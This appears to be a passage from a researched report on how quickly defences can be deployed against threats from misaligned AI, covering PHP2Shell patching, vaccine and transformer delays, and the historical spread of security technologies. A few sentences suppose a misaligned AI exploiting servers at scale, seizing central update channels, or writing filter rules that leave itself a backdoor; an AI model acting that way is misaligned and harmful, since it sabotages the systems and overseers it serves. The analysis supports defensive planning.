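The project had planned to release the fix on 22 October and had given it to Linux distributors in advance so that everyone could update together. On the afternoon of 20 October (all times are UTC), the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a self-employed consultant who had posted them apologised and said a contact had told him there was no embargo. That evening the project brought the release forward by a day. About half an hour later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original.

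At 07:41 on 21 October, Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, published versions containing the fix. The general release came at 14:00, so attackers had more than six hours to compare the old program with the new one while most owners had nothing to install. Chainguard's chief executive defended publishing early and said he had decided to do so after talking to several other researchers.

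Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws before the fix was released. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October against one of its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, and could not explain how the attacker knew of the flaw, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that night, according to a post by its chief executive quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026). Such counts overstate the number of attackers, because some of the traffic comes from defenders. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, named after the nickname for the two flaws, reports that about a third of the recorded traffic from tools with that name was self-labelled as defensive.

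The US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or disconnect. Local government sites in France, the Dutch national digital identity service and the Belgian foreign ministry's websites went offline. The Australian cyber agency's site, which carried its advice on the flaws, also went offline.

### Who installed the fix

IPinfo, which scans the internet, followed 87,865 live websites that ran a supported version of PHP and did not yet show the fix on 22 October. Some were on five networks whose hosting companies update PHP for their customers. Others were on cloud servers at Amazon, DigitalOcean, Oracle and Contabo, where owners have to install updates themselves.

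An exposed site-day is one day that one site spends without the fix. Every site in the comparison lacked the fix for the first day. If the number of sites without it then changed evenly between IPinfo's published counts, 100 managed sites accumulated about 200 exposed site-days in two weeks and 100 owner-updated sites accumulated about 1,180, out of a possible 1,400 for each group.

| | Hosting company updates | Owner updates |
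|---|---|---|
| Showing the fix after two days | 95.6% | 12.5% |
| Showing the fix after two weeks | 96.4% | 22.7% |
| Exposed site-days per 100 sites, first two weeks | about 200 | about 1,180 |
| Added by each further day | about 4 | about 77 |

The sites were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but customers of the hosting companies did not have to do anything, so their own diligence cannot explain the result. Neglect seems habitual among the owners of the cloud sites, because two-thirds of those sites were already at least four releases behind, and fewer than one in five of the outdated sites had the fix two weeks later.

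The comparison exaggerates the gap. IPinfo left out sites that had the fix by 22 October, which removes the quickest owners. Even if half of cloud owners had the fix by then, only about 61% of all cloud owners would have had it after two weeks. Some Linux distributions also repair PHP without changing the version number that IPinfo reads, but few of the cloud sites seemed to run such versions. The five managed networks are only a selection of hosting companies, and others may have been slower. Across the 395 networks with at least 20 sites in the study, the median share with the fix was 32%.

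Large organisations are often slower than this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's found that the median time to patch a flaw was 87 days if attackers were already using it and 107 days otherwise. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they predate the latest AI models. In the PHP case, about half of the sites IPinfo followed had the fix within two weeks, helped by a few large hosting companies.

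If AI had cut PHP's repair work from 71 days to 7, an owner who patched at Moody's median pace would still have left attackers 87 days to study the published fix.

### Versions that nobody maintains

The PHP project no longer supports version 8.1 or older. It made an exception for these flaws and published fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but only as source code, according to its *News Archive* (2026). Someone therefore has to build and install PHP from that source, get a fixed version from another supplier, or move the site to a newer version. Of 265,141 live sites that IPinfo found on versions 5.4 to 8.1, only 2.8% moved to a fixed version in two weeks.

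The security company Censys publishes a wider count in its *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which covers services, meaning programs that answer at an internet address. One machine may run several. Censys found about 32.4 million services on affected versions on 26 October, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Entrevue (2026) reported 29.6 million by 30 October, about 24 million of them on versions that the project had stopped supporting. A count from early November, in @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), was still about 29 million.

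Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that owners updated roughly 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October, but the number of affected services fell by only about 0.7 million a day between 26 and 30 October. Even if everyone on a supported version had updated by then, four-fifths of the affected services would have remained.

These totals could be too high or too low. Censys relies on the version each service reports, so it counts some machines as vulnerable even after their Linux distributor has patched the software. It also leaves out the 61% of PHP services that hide their version, some of which are probably vulnerable.

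Many owners stay on old versions for practical reasons. Georgios Smaragdakis of Delft University of Technology said in IO+'s *PHP vulnerabilities expose the risks of hidden dependencies* (2026) that an old application may work only with a particular version of PHP, and that some servers have gone ten years without an update. Other owners do not know that they use PHP, because they bought a website or an online shop from someone else.

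### Why so few break-ins followed

Three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The clearest case involved 25 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and management servers, three of which seemed to belong to US government environments. The intruders stole passwords and private keys. As this case shows, even network security equipment can contain PHP.

Most unpatched sites were probably safe because the attack was difficult. An attacker has to tailor it to each server's version, memory settings and applications, and servers randomize where they keep code in memory, which makes a remote attack unreliable. The cybersecurity company Kaspersky reported that attackers had picked 240 targets from about 19,000 devices. Many published attack programs did not work reliably on real systems.

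That protection may not last. Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive says works against standard configurations, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The memory problem itself looked too hard to exploit in 2024, but researchers using AI later found a way. Adapting an attack to each server is tedious, but a misaligned AI running thousands of copies of itself could do it.

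### What a rushed patch can break

Updating quickly can also do damage. According to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said in November that, because of patching, some systems failed to restart when the NSA lost its internal network for several days. Central updating can spread mistakes as fast as fixes. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

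Suppose that installing a patch immediately has a 1% chance of taking a site down for two days, that a week of testing would cut the chance to 0.2%, and that a break-in would take up thirty days of work. Testing then saves 0.016 days of downtime on average, which makes the wait worthwhile if the chance of a break-in during that week is below about 1 in 1,900. Judging by the confirmed break-ins, most PHP sites faced a smaller risk than that, so testing first may have been a sensible choice. But nobody could know this on 21 October, and undiscovered break-ins would change the answer.

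Testing every patch for a week also becomes impractical as patches multiply. In November the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws, according to Network Security Magazine's *PHP Fixes 7 Critical Flaws*, so owners who had updated in October had to update again. The US National Vulnerability Database added more than 17,000 flaws in each of October and November, about four times the monthly average for 2025.

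### Where AI could shorten the wait

AI can help most where one operator maintains many machines. A hosting company could use it to try an update on copies of its customers' sites, repair whatever breaks, and release the update in stages. Owners who turn on automatic security updates get part of this benefit, because these updates change less than a full upgrade and are less likely to break a site. But anyone who controls the update system, including a misaligned AI running it, can change nearly every site that uses it within days.

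When owners run their own servers, motivation may matter more than technical help. In October Google announced that its Chrome browser would soon stop trusting one of the digital certificates used to verify websites' identities. Of 643 university web addresses that IPinfo checked, 88% still depended on that certificate on 21 October and 9% a week later. Replacing a certificate is easier than upgrading PHP, but these owners also knew their sites would stop working for visitors if they did nothing.

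Abandoned systems are the hardest case. AI could rewrite an old application to run on a current version of PHP, but somebody has to ask for the work, since a defensive AI cannot lawfully log in to a stranger's server uninvited. Companies such as Cloudflare can filter the traffic of customers who have not updated, but a filter had no telltale text to look for with these flaws, because the attack works by making a request fail at the wrong moment. Most abandoned sites control nothing vital, but an intruder could use them to attack other systems.

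PHP 8.2 loses support on 31 December 2026, and any site still running it will then be unsupported. If the figure for owner-updated sites were again 23% two weeks after the next serious PHP flaw, and Censys found even more services on unsupported versions, then AI would have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their removal from most of these machines.

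## How fast physical systems can be defended

Owners of PHP websites could download the fix, but defences made of equipment, buildings and medicines also need factories, delivery and people to install or administer them. Buterin's plan for surviving a misaligned AI relies on air filters, lamps, quick tests and stronger immunity as well as secure code. The disagreement is about whether people can renew these physical defences as fast as threats appear.

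Renewing a physical defence requires detecting the threat, then designing, testing, approving, manufacturing and installing a new defence. AI helps most with design, which is mainly work on information, and it can also speed up detection by sorting through large amounts of data. Testing often has to wait for bodies or machines to respond, while manufacture and installation need materials and workers.

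### A vaccine, step by step

A 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested these steps. Its cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire strain, and no vaccine against Bundibugyo had been approved. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, report that an international emergency was declared on 17 May, 12 days after the first reported cases. The first volunteer in a safety trial received a dose 80 days after the first report, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

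Better design could not fix one gap in Ebola detection. The test that frontline staff used most recognises the Zaire strain but not Bundibugyo, which substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of cases, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026).

The Serum Institute of India made vaccine doses for the first trial in two weeks once it had the materials, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), a briefing from CEPI, the coalition that funds much of the vaccine work. By day 75 of the emergency, at the end of July, the institute had stockpiled 620,000 doses, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75*. But the trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease gave its first dose only around 30 November, nearly 200 days after the emergency was declared, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine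 Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC*. By then the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in 36 hours, so an AI that designed a vaccine instantly would save less than 1% of the 200 days. Testing whether the vaccine works takes longer, because researchers have to vaccinate the contacts of infected people and wait to see who falls ill. A blood test that reliably predicted protection would shorten this, but CEPI says scientists still cannot measure the immune response quickly. It also blames delays on moving survivors' samples across borders and securing the agreements to do so. AI could draft those agreements in minutes, but governments and laboratories would still have to sign them.

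Authorities can save time by accepting more risk. They released 50,000 doses of Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against the Zaire strain of Ebola, for frontline workers without reliable evidence that it protects people from the Bundibugyo strain. They might do the same with a new vaccine in a worse emergency, although 620,000 doses would cover fewer than 1% of the country's people.

The response to the Bundibugyo emergency tested the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. On day 100 of the Bundibugyo emergency, 25 August, the two most advanced vaccines designed for the virus were still in safety trials. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) had concluded in January that the target was out of reach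 in many areas and that funding was shrinking. Lurie and Kelland still consider the goal within reach, but accept that the faster response did not change the course of the epidemic.

### From a browser to a transformer

Physical systems can take longer to update than software, for reasons that vary by system. Google has issued weekly security updates for Chrome since 2023, and these need no factory and usually install themselves. American nuclear plants usually stop every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and engineers have to wait for a stop to change equipment that must otherwise stay on. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, aims to decide within 90 review days on most devices that need its standard clearance.

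Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way through the grid, take much longer to obtain. *Mind the gap*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, put the average wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

The time needed to clean the air in whole buildings varies too much for a single figure, but a French trial gives a sense of scale. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, the organisers installed 848 ultraviolet units in the shared areas of 12 nursing homes, or about 71 in each. The table assumes a crew can install eight units a day.

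| Defence | Time | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Browser update | About a week between releases | Testing |
| Industrial controller, in a plant that stops every 18 to 24 months | 9 to 12 months' average wait for the next stop | Installation |
| Hospital device that needs new clearance | Up to 90 review days, plus the maker's own tests | Testing and approval |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average in 2025, up to four years in 2026 | Manufacture |
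| Vaccine against Bundibugyo virus | Nearly 200 days to the start of the efficacy trial | Testing |
| Air cleaning in one nursing home | About nine days for one crew | Installation |

Most security patches for hospital devices do not need new clearance, so the 90-day clearance period applies only to larger changes. Hospital staff still have to find each device and take it out of use to update it.

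Large transformers take a long time to make because each has its own specification and tests, so factories cannot mass-produce them, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin. The wait was only about 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Demand has since grown faster than factories, partly because data centres compete with power companies for production slots. Power Magazine reports an estimated shortfall of 30% for 2025. If factories meet 70% of orders, each year adds about five months of output to the queue. AI could help engineers design transformers faster, but the orders would still join the same queue. The practical answer for defenders is to buy spares years before they need them.

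### Why operational technology waits

An industrial controller is a small computer that opens a valve or starts a motor when a sensor reading crosses a limit. An attacker who changes its instructions could damage the equipment it runs. A faulty patch could do the same, so engineers first test patches on a spare controller. If the controller belongs to a safety system, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high, they may also have to reassess the whole system and have it certified again. They then wait until the plant is shut down to install the patch.

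Suppose a plant can install patches only when it shuts down, every 18 months, and a patch needs three months of testing. If the patch arrives at a random time, the plant is exposed for a year on average, with three months of testing and nine months of waiting for the next shutdown. If AI cut the testing to a week, the average would still be more than nine months. Some plants have duplicate controllers and can update one while the other runs, which removes most of the wait.

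The equipment also lasts a long time. The American standards institute NIST, in its guide to securing operational technology, gives typical component lifetimes of 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for ordinary office computers. A plant may therefore still be using a controller whose maker has stopped issuing patches.

Operators can protect some controllers without patching them, by disconnecting them from the internet or putting a filter in front of them that passes only the few commands the plant uses. They can often do this without stopping any machinery. AI could help by mapping old networks and writing the filter's rules. For the next few years, this approach looks more realistic for hardening old plants than AI-written patches. It does not help against an intruder who is already behind the filter, or against an AI that wrote the rules and left itself a way through.

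Operators also have reason to be wary of AI tools. Bengio and colleagues note that the lack of standard quality-assurance methods makes these tools hard to adopt in critical sectors, a constraint attackers do not face. If a defender's tool made one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 changes, a utility making 5,000 changes a year could expect about five, which may be more than it can accept. An attacker whose tool succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts could expect five successes from 5,000 attempts.

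### Buterin's eighteenfold cut

Part of the case for physical defence against disease comes from *My response to AI 2027*, in which Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these could cut transmission 18-fold, which he thinks is about enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

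A disease dies out when each infected person passes it to fewer than one other on average. In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1, with no margin at the top of the range. A person with a typical flu strain infects 1.5 to 2 others, so flu would need only a twofold cut.

The full 18 also requires the measures to be in place wherever people infect each other. The next table shows the effect of partial coverage, where coverage is the share of transmission that a measure reaches. In the middle column, the three measures reach different parts of transmission independently. In the last column, the same people and places get all three measures and everyone else gets none.

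| Coverage | Cut if coverage is independent | Cut if coverage is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |

The last column is probably closer to what would happen, since rich cities would likely buy all three first. Coverage of 50% might stop flu, but measles would still spread at 80%.

The three factors could also overlap. If quick tests send infected people home, more of the remaining transmission happens in homes, which may have no air cleaning. Diagnosis might contribute nothing at first if the test misses the new germ, as happened with Bundibugyo, and the reduction would then be sixfold. Overlap can also help, because people breathe in fewer germs when the air is cleaner, and a stronger immune system may then cope with those that remain.

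Cleaning the air can also reduce transmission only so far, because filters and lamps do little about a cough at close range. If half of all infections pass between people standing close together, removing every germ from the rest of the room would only halve transmission. A fourfold cut is possible only if at least three-quarters of infections happen at longer range. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) wrote in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* that they knew of no data on how much each route contributes.

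### What trials of cleaner air found

Hay and colleagues randomly assigned English care homes to receive portable air filters or to carry on as usual. In the 91 homes that finished the trial, residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, against 1.04 for the others. After adjustment, the rate with filters was 8% lower, but the uncertainty ranged from 36% lower to 33% higher. Even a 36% reduction would be only a 1.6-fold cut, far short of a fourfold cut.

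However, residents disliked noise and draughts, so the bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting and cleaned only 60 cubic metres of air an hour. That is fewer than two air changes an hour in a 36-cubic-metre bedroom, while American health officials recommend at least five. Care-home staff also wash and feed residents at close range, where filters help least, so schools or offices might benefit more. But the trial does show a practical problem with Buterin's estimate, since people may not tolerate the settings it needs.

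Ultraviolet light can kill germs silently. A 2025 trial, *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested lamps in the shared areas of homes for older people. Infection rates did not differ significantly within each period of the study, but a model covering all the periods estimated 12.2% fewer infections with UV light. If cleaner air did no better than that everywhere, Buterin's figure of 18 would fall to about 5.

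Much of the hope now rests on far-ultraviolet light, a shorter wavelength that kills germs but barely penetrates skin, so lamps can shine on occupied rooms. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 Danish care facilities, but only two got lamps, and they were not chosen at random. One of the study's affiliations is a company in the ultraviolet business. A larger trial, described in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, will compare far-ultraviolet lamps with identical-looking placebo lamps over three years and should give much stronger evidence.

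Even lamps that worked perfectly would have to be installed. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings, according to its 2018 survey. If a crew of two needed three days for each, the job would occupy about 77,000 crews for a year, or nearly a fifth of the country's electricians, not counting the work on homes. Buterin expects AI to install the lamps, which seems plausible once the robots exist and some of them work for the defenders. The danger may be greater before then, if AI becomes very good at biology and hacking while electricians still have to do the installation.

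### The attacker's own delays

An attacker who needs factories, drones or an army also has to build them, which is why Davidson thought a defender could tolerate being six months behind. An AI that wanted new data centres or robot factories would have to wait for transformers like every other buyer, and its orders might expose it.

Suppose an attacker needs 36 months to prepare an attack, and the defenders need 30 months to build a defense against it. The defenders finish in time only if they notice within the first six months. If the attacker hides its purpose for a year, the defenders finish six months too late, even though they build faster.

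An attacker can avoid the delay of building equipment by using what already exists. For example, an intruder could ruin a transformer through the computers that control it, and the owner may wait more than two years for a replacement. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI does need new factories, but governments pay for them.

Anything that copies itself also favours the attacker. If cases of a contagious disease double every week, they multiply about 20,000-fold in 100 days with no further effort by whoever released it, while defenders must make and deliver something for each person they protect. Attackers and defenders therefore face roughly equal delays in a slow military build-up, but very unequal delays in sabotage or an epidemic. For the last two, defenders need equipment already in place, such as installed lamps, stored vaccines and spare transformers.

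### Timing the defences

CEPI wants manufacturers, laboratories and regulators to rehearse vaccine development in simulation exercises. A government could go further by calling a drill without warning, using a harmless stand-in for a new virus, and timing every step from the first sample to the delivery of placebo doses in a dozen towns. It could repeat the drill each year with the newest AI. If design time fell from days to hours but the total barely changed, AI would be speeding up a step that was not causing most of the delay. Drills cannot time an efficacy trial, which depends on people catching the disease, so that figure would have to come from outbreaks like Bundibugyo.

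Similar tests would work for equipment. A regulator could ask every water company to install a harmless controller update and count how many had done so after a month and after a year. Power companies could practise replacing a large transformer from spare stock.

The most useful evidence on cleaner air would come from randomised trials in schools and offices, with enough airflow or light to match Buterin's assumptions. If the equipment halved infections, his approach would be promising against flu-like diseases even with partial coverage. If strong, well-used equipment still cut infections by only about 12%, defenders would have to rely far more on tests and vaccines, which take time to adapt to each new germ.

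## How fast earlier security technologies spread

Each drill or trial times a single defence. Hardening as a whole has a longer record, because people have been adding new security technologies to the internet, phones and payment systems for thirty years. Most of these technologies spread slowly, so optimists need a reason to think AI-driven hardening will be different.

Forecasters call this use of the past the reference-class method, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster collects similar projects, starts from their typical result and adjusts only for differences that matter, rather than imagining how the project will go. A couple who expect a new kitchen in four weeks would first ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. People mostly argue about which cases count as similar.

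### Defaults set by a few companies

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, dates from the mid-1990s. For years website owners usually had to buy the certificates it depends on and renew them by hand. The non-profit Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic, and issued its first publicly trusted one in September 2015 (Conffab, *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, 2025). Browser makers also began labelling unencrypted pages as not secure. By November 2016, more than half the pages that Chrome users opened on desktop computers came over HTTPS (Google, 2016). In mid-2026, encryption covered almost 99% of human requests on Cloudflare's network but only 88% of bot requests (TechnologyChecker, *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026*, 2026).

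Post-quantum encryption protects messages against future quantum computers, which could break today's methods and read traffic that spies are recording now. Cloudflare turned it on for its servers in October 2022, and Google made it the default in desktop Chrome in March 2024. Users had to do nothing, and the share of human traffic on Cloudflare's network using it rose from 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) to over 65% by April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). But Google had first tried it in Chrome in 2016. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that Chrome would have switched about five years earlier if some network equipment had not failed when a connection's opening message was too long for one packet.

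Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Google offered it to all its users in 2011, and in 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google switched it on for more than 150 million people and said that break-ins to their accounts halved. By late 2024 it said that about 70% of regular users had it. In organisations, administrators decide whether to use it, and Microsoft reported that only 22% of its login service's customers used strong authentication at the end of 2021.

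Android's move to memory-safe code depended on one company's programmers. Google began supporting Rust in Android in 2021, and in the first three quarters of 2025 its own programmers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell from over 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Most of the old C and C++ is still there, but Google had found that memory errors are concentrated in recent code, so changing the language of new code had a large effect. Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory errors per line, but that estimate is based on a single flaw found in the Rust code, which researchers have had much less time to examine than the C and C++.

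### A shift of liability

American shops accepted magnetic-stripe cards, which are easy to copy, long after much of the world had moved to chips. Visa announced its plan for chip cards in August 2011. From October 2015, the card networks made the shop or bank that had not adopted chips pay for counterfeit fraud. Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10* puts spending on the change at $10.5 billion in 2015 alone.

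Chips handled 1.98% of in-person card payments in the United States at the end of 2015 and 18.6% a year later, according to Stewart in *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*. The share was 53.5% in 2018 and 63% in 2019, Digital Transactions reported, and 93.5% in 2024. Liability for fraud gave shops a reason to adopt chips, but they had to wait for testing. Certifying a simple terminal took three or four weeks, while larger systems combining software, hardware and processing from different companies took four to six months. While the United States lagged, criminals moved their card fraud there from countries that already had chips.

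### Separate action by every owner

The slowest technologies to spread were those that thousands or millions of owners each had to adopt. Internet networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a network can divert traffic by claiming addresses that belong to someone else. RPKI, whose design was published in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement naming the network allowed to announce those addresses. Other networks can then filter out false claims.

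*RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that signed statements covered a majority of routes under IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, on 1 May 2024. By June 2026 they covered 67% of all announced routes, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Signing can go quickly when one body does it for many networks. China's internet registry raised the country's coverage from 4% to 81% within months in 2026, according to Kentik.

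A signature protects a route only if other networks check it. In February 2026, only 26.6% of the measurement points used by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, had filtering. Assuming signing and filtering were independent, about 16% of pairs of route and measurement point had both. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that operators sign first because it is low-risk, and put off filtering because they fear dropping legitimate traffic.

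DNSSEC has done worst. It adds signatures to the internet's address book so that a computer can detect a forged entry. After 20 years, 36% of users' lookups pass through a server that checks signatures, but only 7% of domains have them, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). Internet providers largely decide whether signatures are checked, and domain owners largely decide whether to add them. A mistake in signing can take a site offline, and some providers have been turning the checks off, APNIC (2025) found.

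The table shows how long each technology took to go from introduction to majority use. These times depend heavily on the starting point. HTTPS took about 21 years from the first browsers that supported it, but only one year from Let's Encrypt's first certificate.

| Technology | Introduced | Passed half | Years | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum encryption | 2022 (server default) | 2025 | 3 | Over 65% of human traffic, April 2026 |
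| Rust in Android | 2021 | 2025 | 4 | Over half of net new system code, 2025 |
| US chip cards | 2011 | By 2018 | 7 | 93.5% of in-person payments, 2024 |
| Multi-factor login (Google) | 2011 | 2018–2024 | 7–13 | About 70% of regular users, 2024 |
| RPKI signing | 2012 | 2024 | 12 | 67% of routes, June 2026 |
| HTTPS | About 1995 | 2016 | 21 | Almost 99% of human requests, 2026 |
| DNSSEC signing | 2005 | Not yet | Over 20 | 7% of domains, 2025 |

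The median time for these technologies to reach half of their users is between 7 and 12 years, depending on when multi-factor login passed that point. Counting HTTPS adoption from the launch of Let's Encrypt keeps the median in that range. The average can't be calculated because DNSSEC has not yet reached half of its users. If defenders had only three years before a dangerous AI appeared, hardening would have to spread two to four times as fast as the median just to reach half of its users. The true median is probably longer, because all of these technologies were heavily promoted and people forget the ones that failed.

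### From 10% to 90%

The time between 10% and 90% use is a better measure of spread, because it ignores the years when hardly anybody used a technology. Estimating it for HTTPS takes some extrapolation. HTTPS made up about 30–45% of Chrome traffic in 2015 and 95–99% by 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026* (2025). If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, the odds (the share using it divided by the share not using it) grow by the same factor every year.

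At the midpoint of each range, the odds rose from 0.6 to about 32 in five years, a 54-fold increase, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90%, an 81-fold rise in odds from 1/9 to 9, takes about five and a half years. The ends of the ranges give four and seven years.

The same calculation gives a very different result for Firefox, about 24 years. The share of Firefox traffic using HTTPS rose from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80% in December 2025, according to Let's Encrypt figures relayed by Willison (2025). Traffic that doesn't switch to HTTPS can dominate the result, and some of it involves equipment. Firefox could not upgrade 7.9% of page loads to HTTPS, and pages on local networks, which cannot easily get certificates, accounted for 5.5 of those 7.9 percentage points (Mozilla, 2025).

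By comparison, DNSSEC signing has not reached 10%, the point where the count starts. At its average pace of 7 points in 20 years, it would need another 237 years to reach 90%. That figure is not a forecast, but when times range from five and a half years to 237, their average gives little guidance. The factors that affect the speed of AI-driven hardening matter more than how long the typical security technology took.

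### The Year 2000 repair

Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Organisations in every sector had to find and fix these programs by the same date. The research firm Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion, and the US Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion for the United States.

American federal agencies reported that about a fifth of their most critical systems were ready for the year 2000 in May 1997, and 99.9% by December 1999. None of the technologies in the table went from a fifth to near-complete adoption that quickly. However, the figures are self-reported and cover only the systems the agencies had put first, and a repair inside one organisation is easier than a change that other organisations have to match.

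Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent on preparation was wasted, because countries and small firms that had prepared little also had few failures, and most faults could have been fixed when they appeared. Defenders of the effort reply that those countries depended less on old computers and received corrected software from suppliers elsewhere. Some uncorrected faults did cause harm, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. It remains doubtful whether all the spending was necessary, but the episode shows that owners in many sectors can repair old systems together when they believe the deadline is real.

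The Year 2000 deadline was also unusually convincing, because everyone knew it, nobody could postpone it, and owners who did nothing expected to suffer the failure themselves. Government deadlines for post-quantum encryption are weaker, because a later president could move them. In June 2026 the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* ordered a migration, and federal agencies' high-value systems have until the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for digital signatures, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The threat from misaligned AI has no date, and the Year 2000 repairers faced no adversary looking for what they missed.

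### Whether cheap AI labour changes the class

Much of the delay in these cases was skilled work that AI could do cheaply. When Cloudflare upgraded its internal connections, it asked every engineering team to stop and list what its products secured. Most upgrades were simple, and many teams had already finished theirs, but it took time to find that out. AI could also have tested chip-card systems in parallel and tracked down the equipment that broke Chrome's early experiments. A hospital with two IT staff might then get the kind of technical help that only a browser maker could afford before.

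Automation has already brought some large changes without AI. One example is free certificates, and another is a newer Cloudflare system that tests which encryption methods each customer's own server accepts, tries the best one on a small part of the traffic, and reverts if connections need more retries. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) reports that post-quantum connections to the servers in the rollout grew from roughly 25 billion to 45 billion a day, with nothing for most owners to configure. The system is a good model for what optimists expect of AI because it removes the need for expertise and handles most compatibility problems by measuring first.

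It is also limited to what a server already supports. Support among customers' servers rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 12.8% in 2026. Owners of the other servers have to update their software or have a hosting company do it, as in the PHP case.

The slow spread of DNSSEC is harder for the optimists to explain, because the labour problem there has largely been solved. Registries for the Swiss, Czech and Swedish domains, among others, already update signatures automatically. For .com, which holds 42% of all domains, automation needs approval from ICANN, the body that oversees internet names, and small differences between existing systems have delayed it. AI could have drafted common rules quickly, but the registries, registrars and operators would still have had to agree on them. Domain owners would also have to want signatures, and many see little benefit in them.

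AI might reduce the reluctance too. An operator who is afraid to filter false routes could have an AI replay a month of traffic and show exactly what the filter would have dropped. But this works only if the operator trusts the AI, and letting an AI change a live network is itself a new security practice that would take time to spread. Vendors could speed this up by making AI maintenance a default. Historically, defaults have spread security technologies fastest, but a misaligned AI would also most like to control this channel, as it would the central updating of PHP.

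Cheap labour probably brings some kinds of hardening closer to the speed of the fastest earlier security technologies, without moving all hardening outside the historical range. The case for faster spread is strongest for software that a vendor already updates, and weakest where several parties must agree or the owner gains little. Economic incentives often leave both owners and vendors with little to gain.

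### Rates that would favour each side

Post-quantum support on owners' own servers is a useful gauge because it was at 12.8% in 2026 and depends on very many people acting. If it passes 50% by the end of 2028, it would be on pace to go from 10% to 90% in about five years, close to the pace of HTTPS in Chrome. If it has reached only 25% by then, the same rise would take more than ten years, which would support the pessimists. Common encryption software now includes the feature by default, so a fast rise would not prove that AI caused it. To test that, researchers would have to compare owners who let AI maintain their servers with similar owners who do not.

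Route filtering would be a cleaner test, since the tools have existed for years and fear of disruption is a major reason operators hold back. Growth from 26.6% to more than half of APNIC's vantage points by the end of 2028 would suggest that AI can overcome caution as well as cost, while a figure still below 35% would suggest that it cannot.

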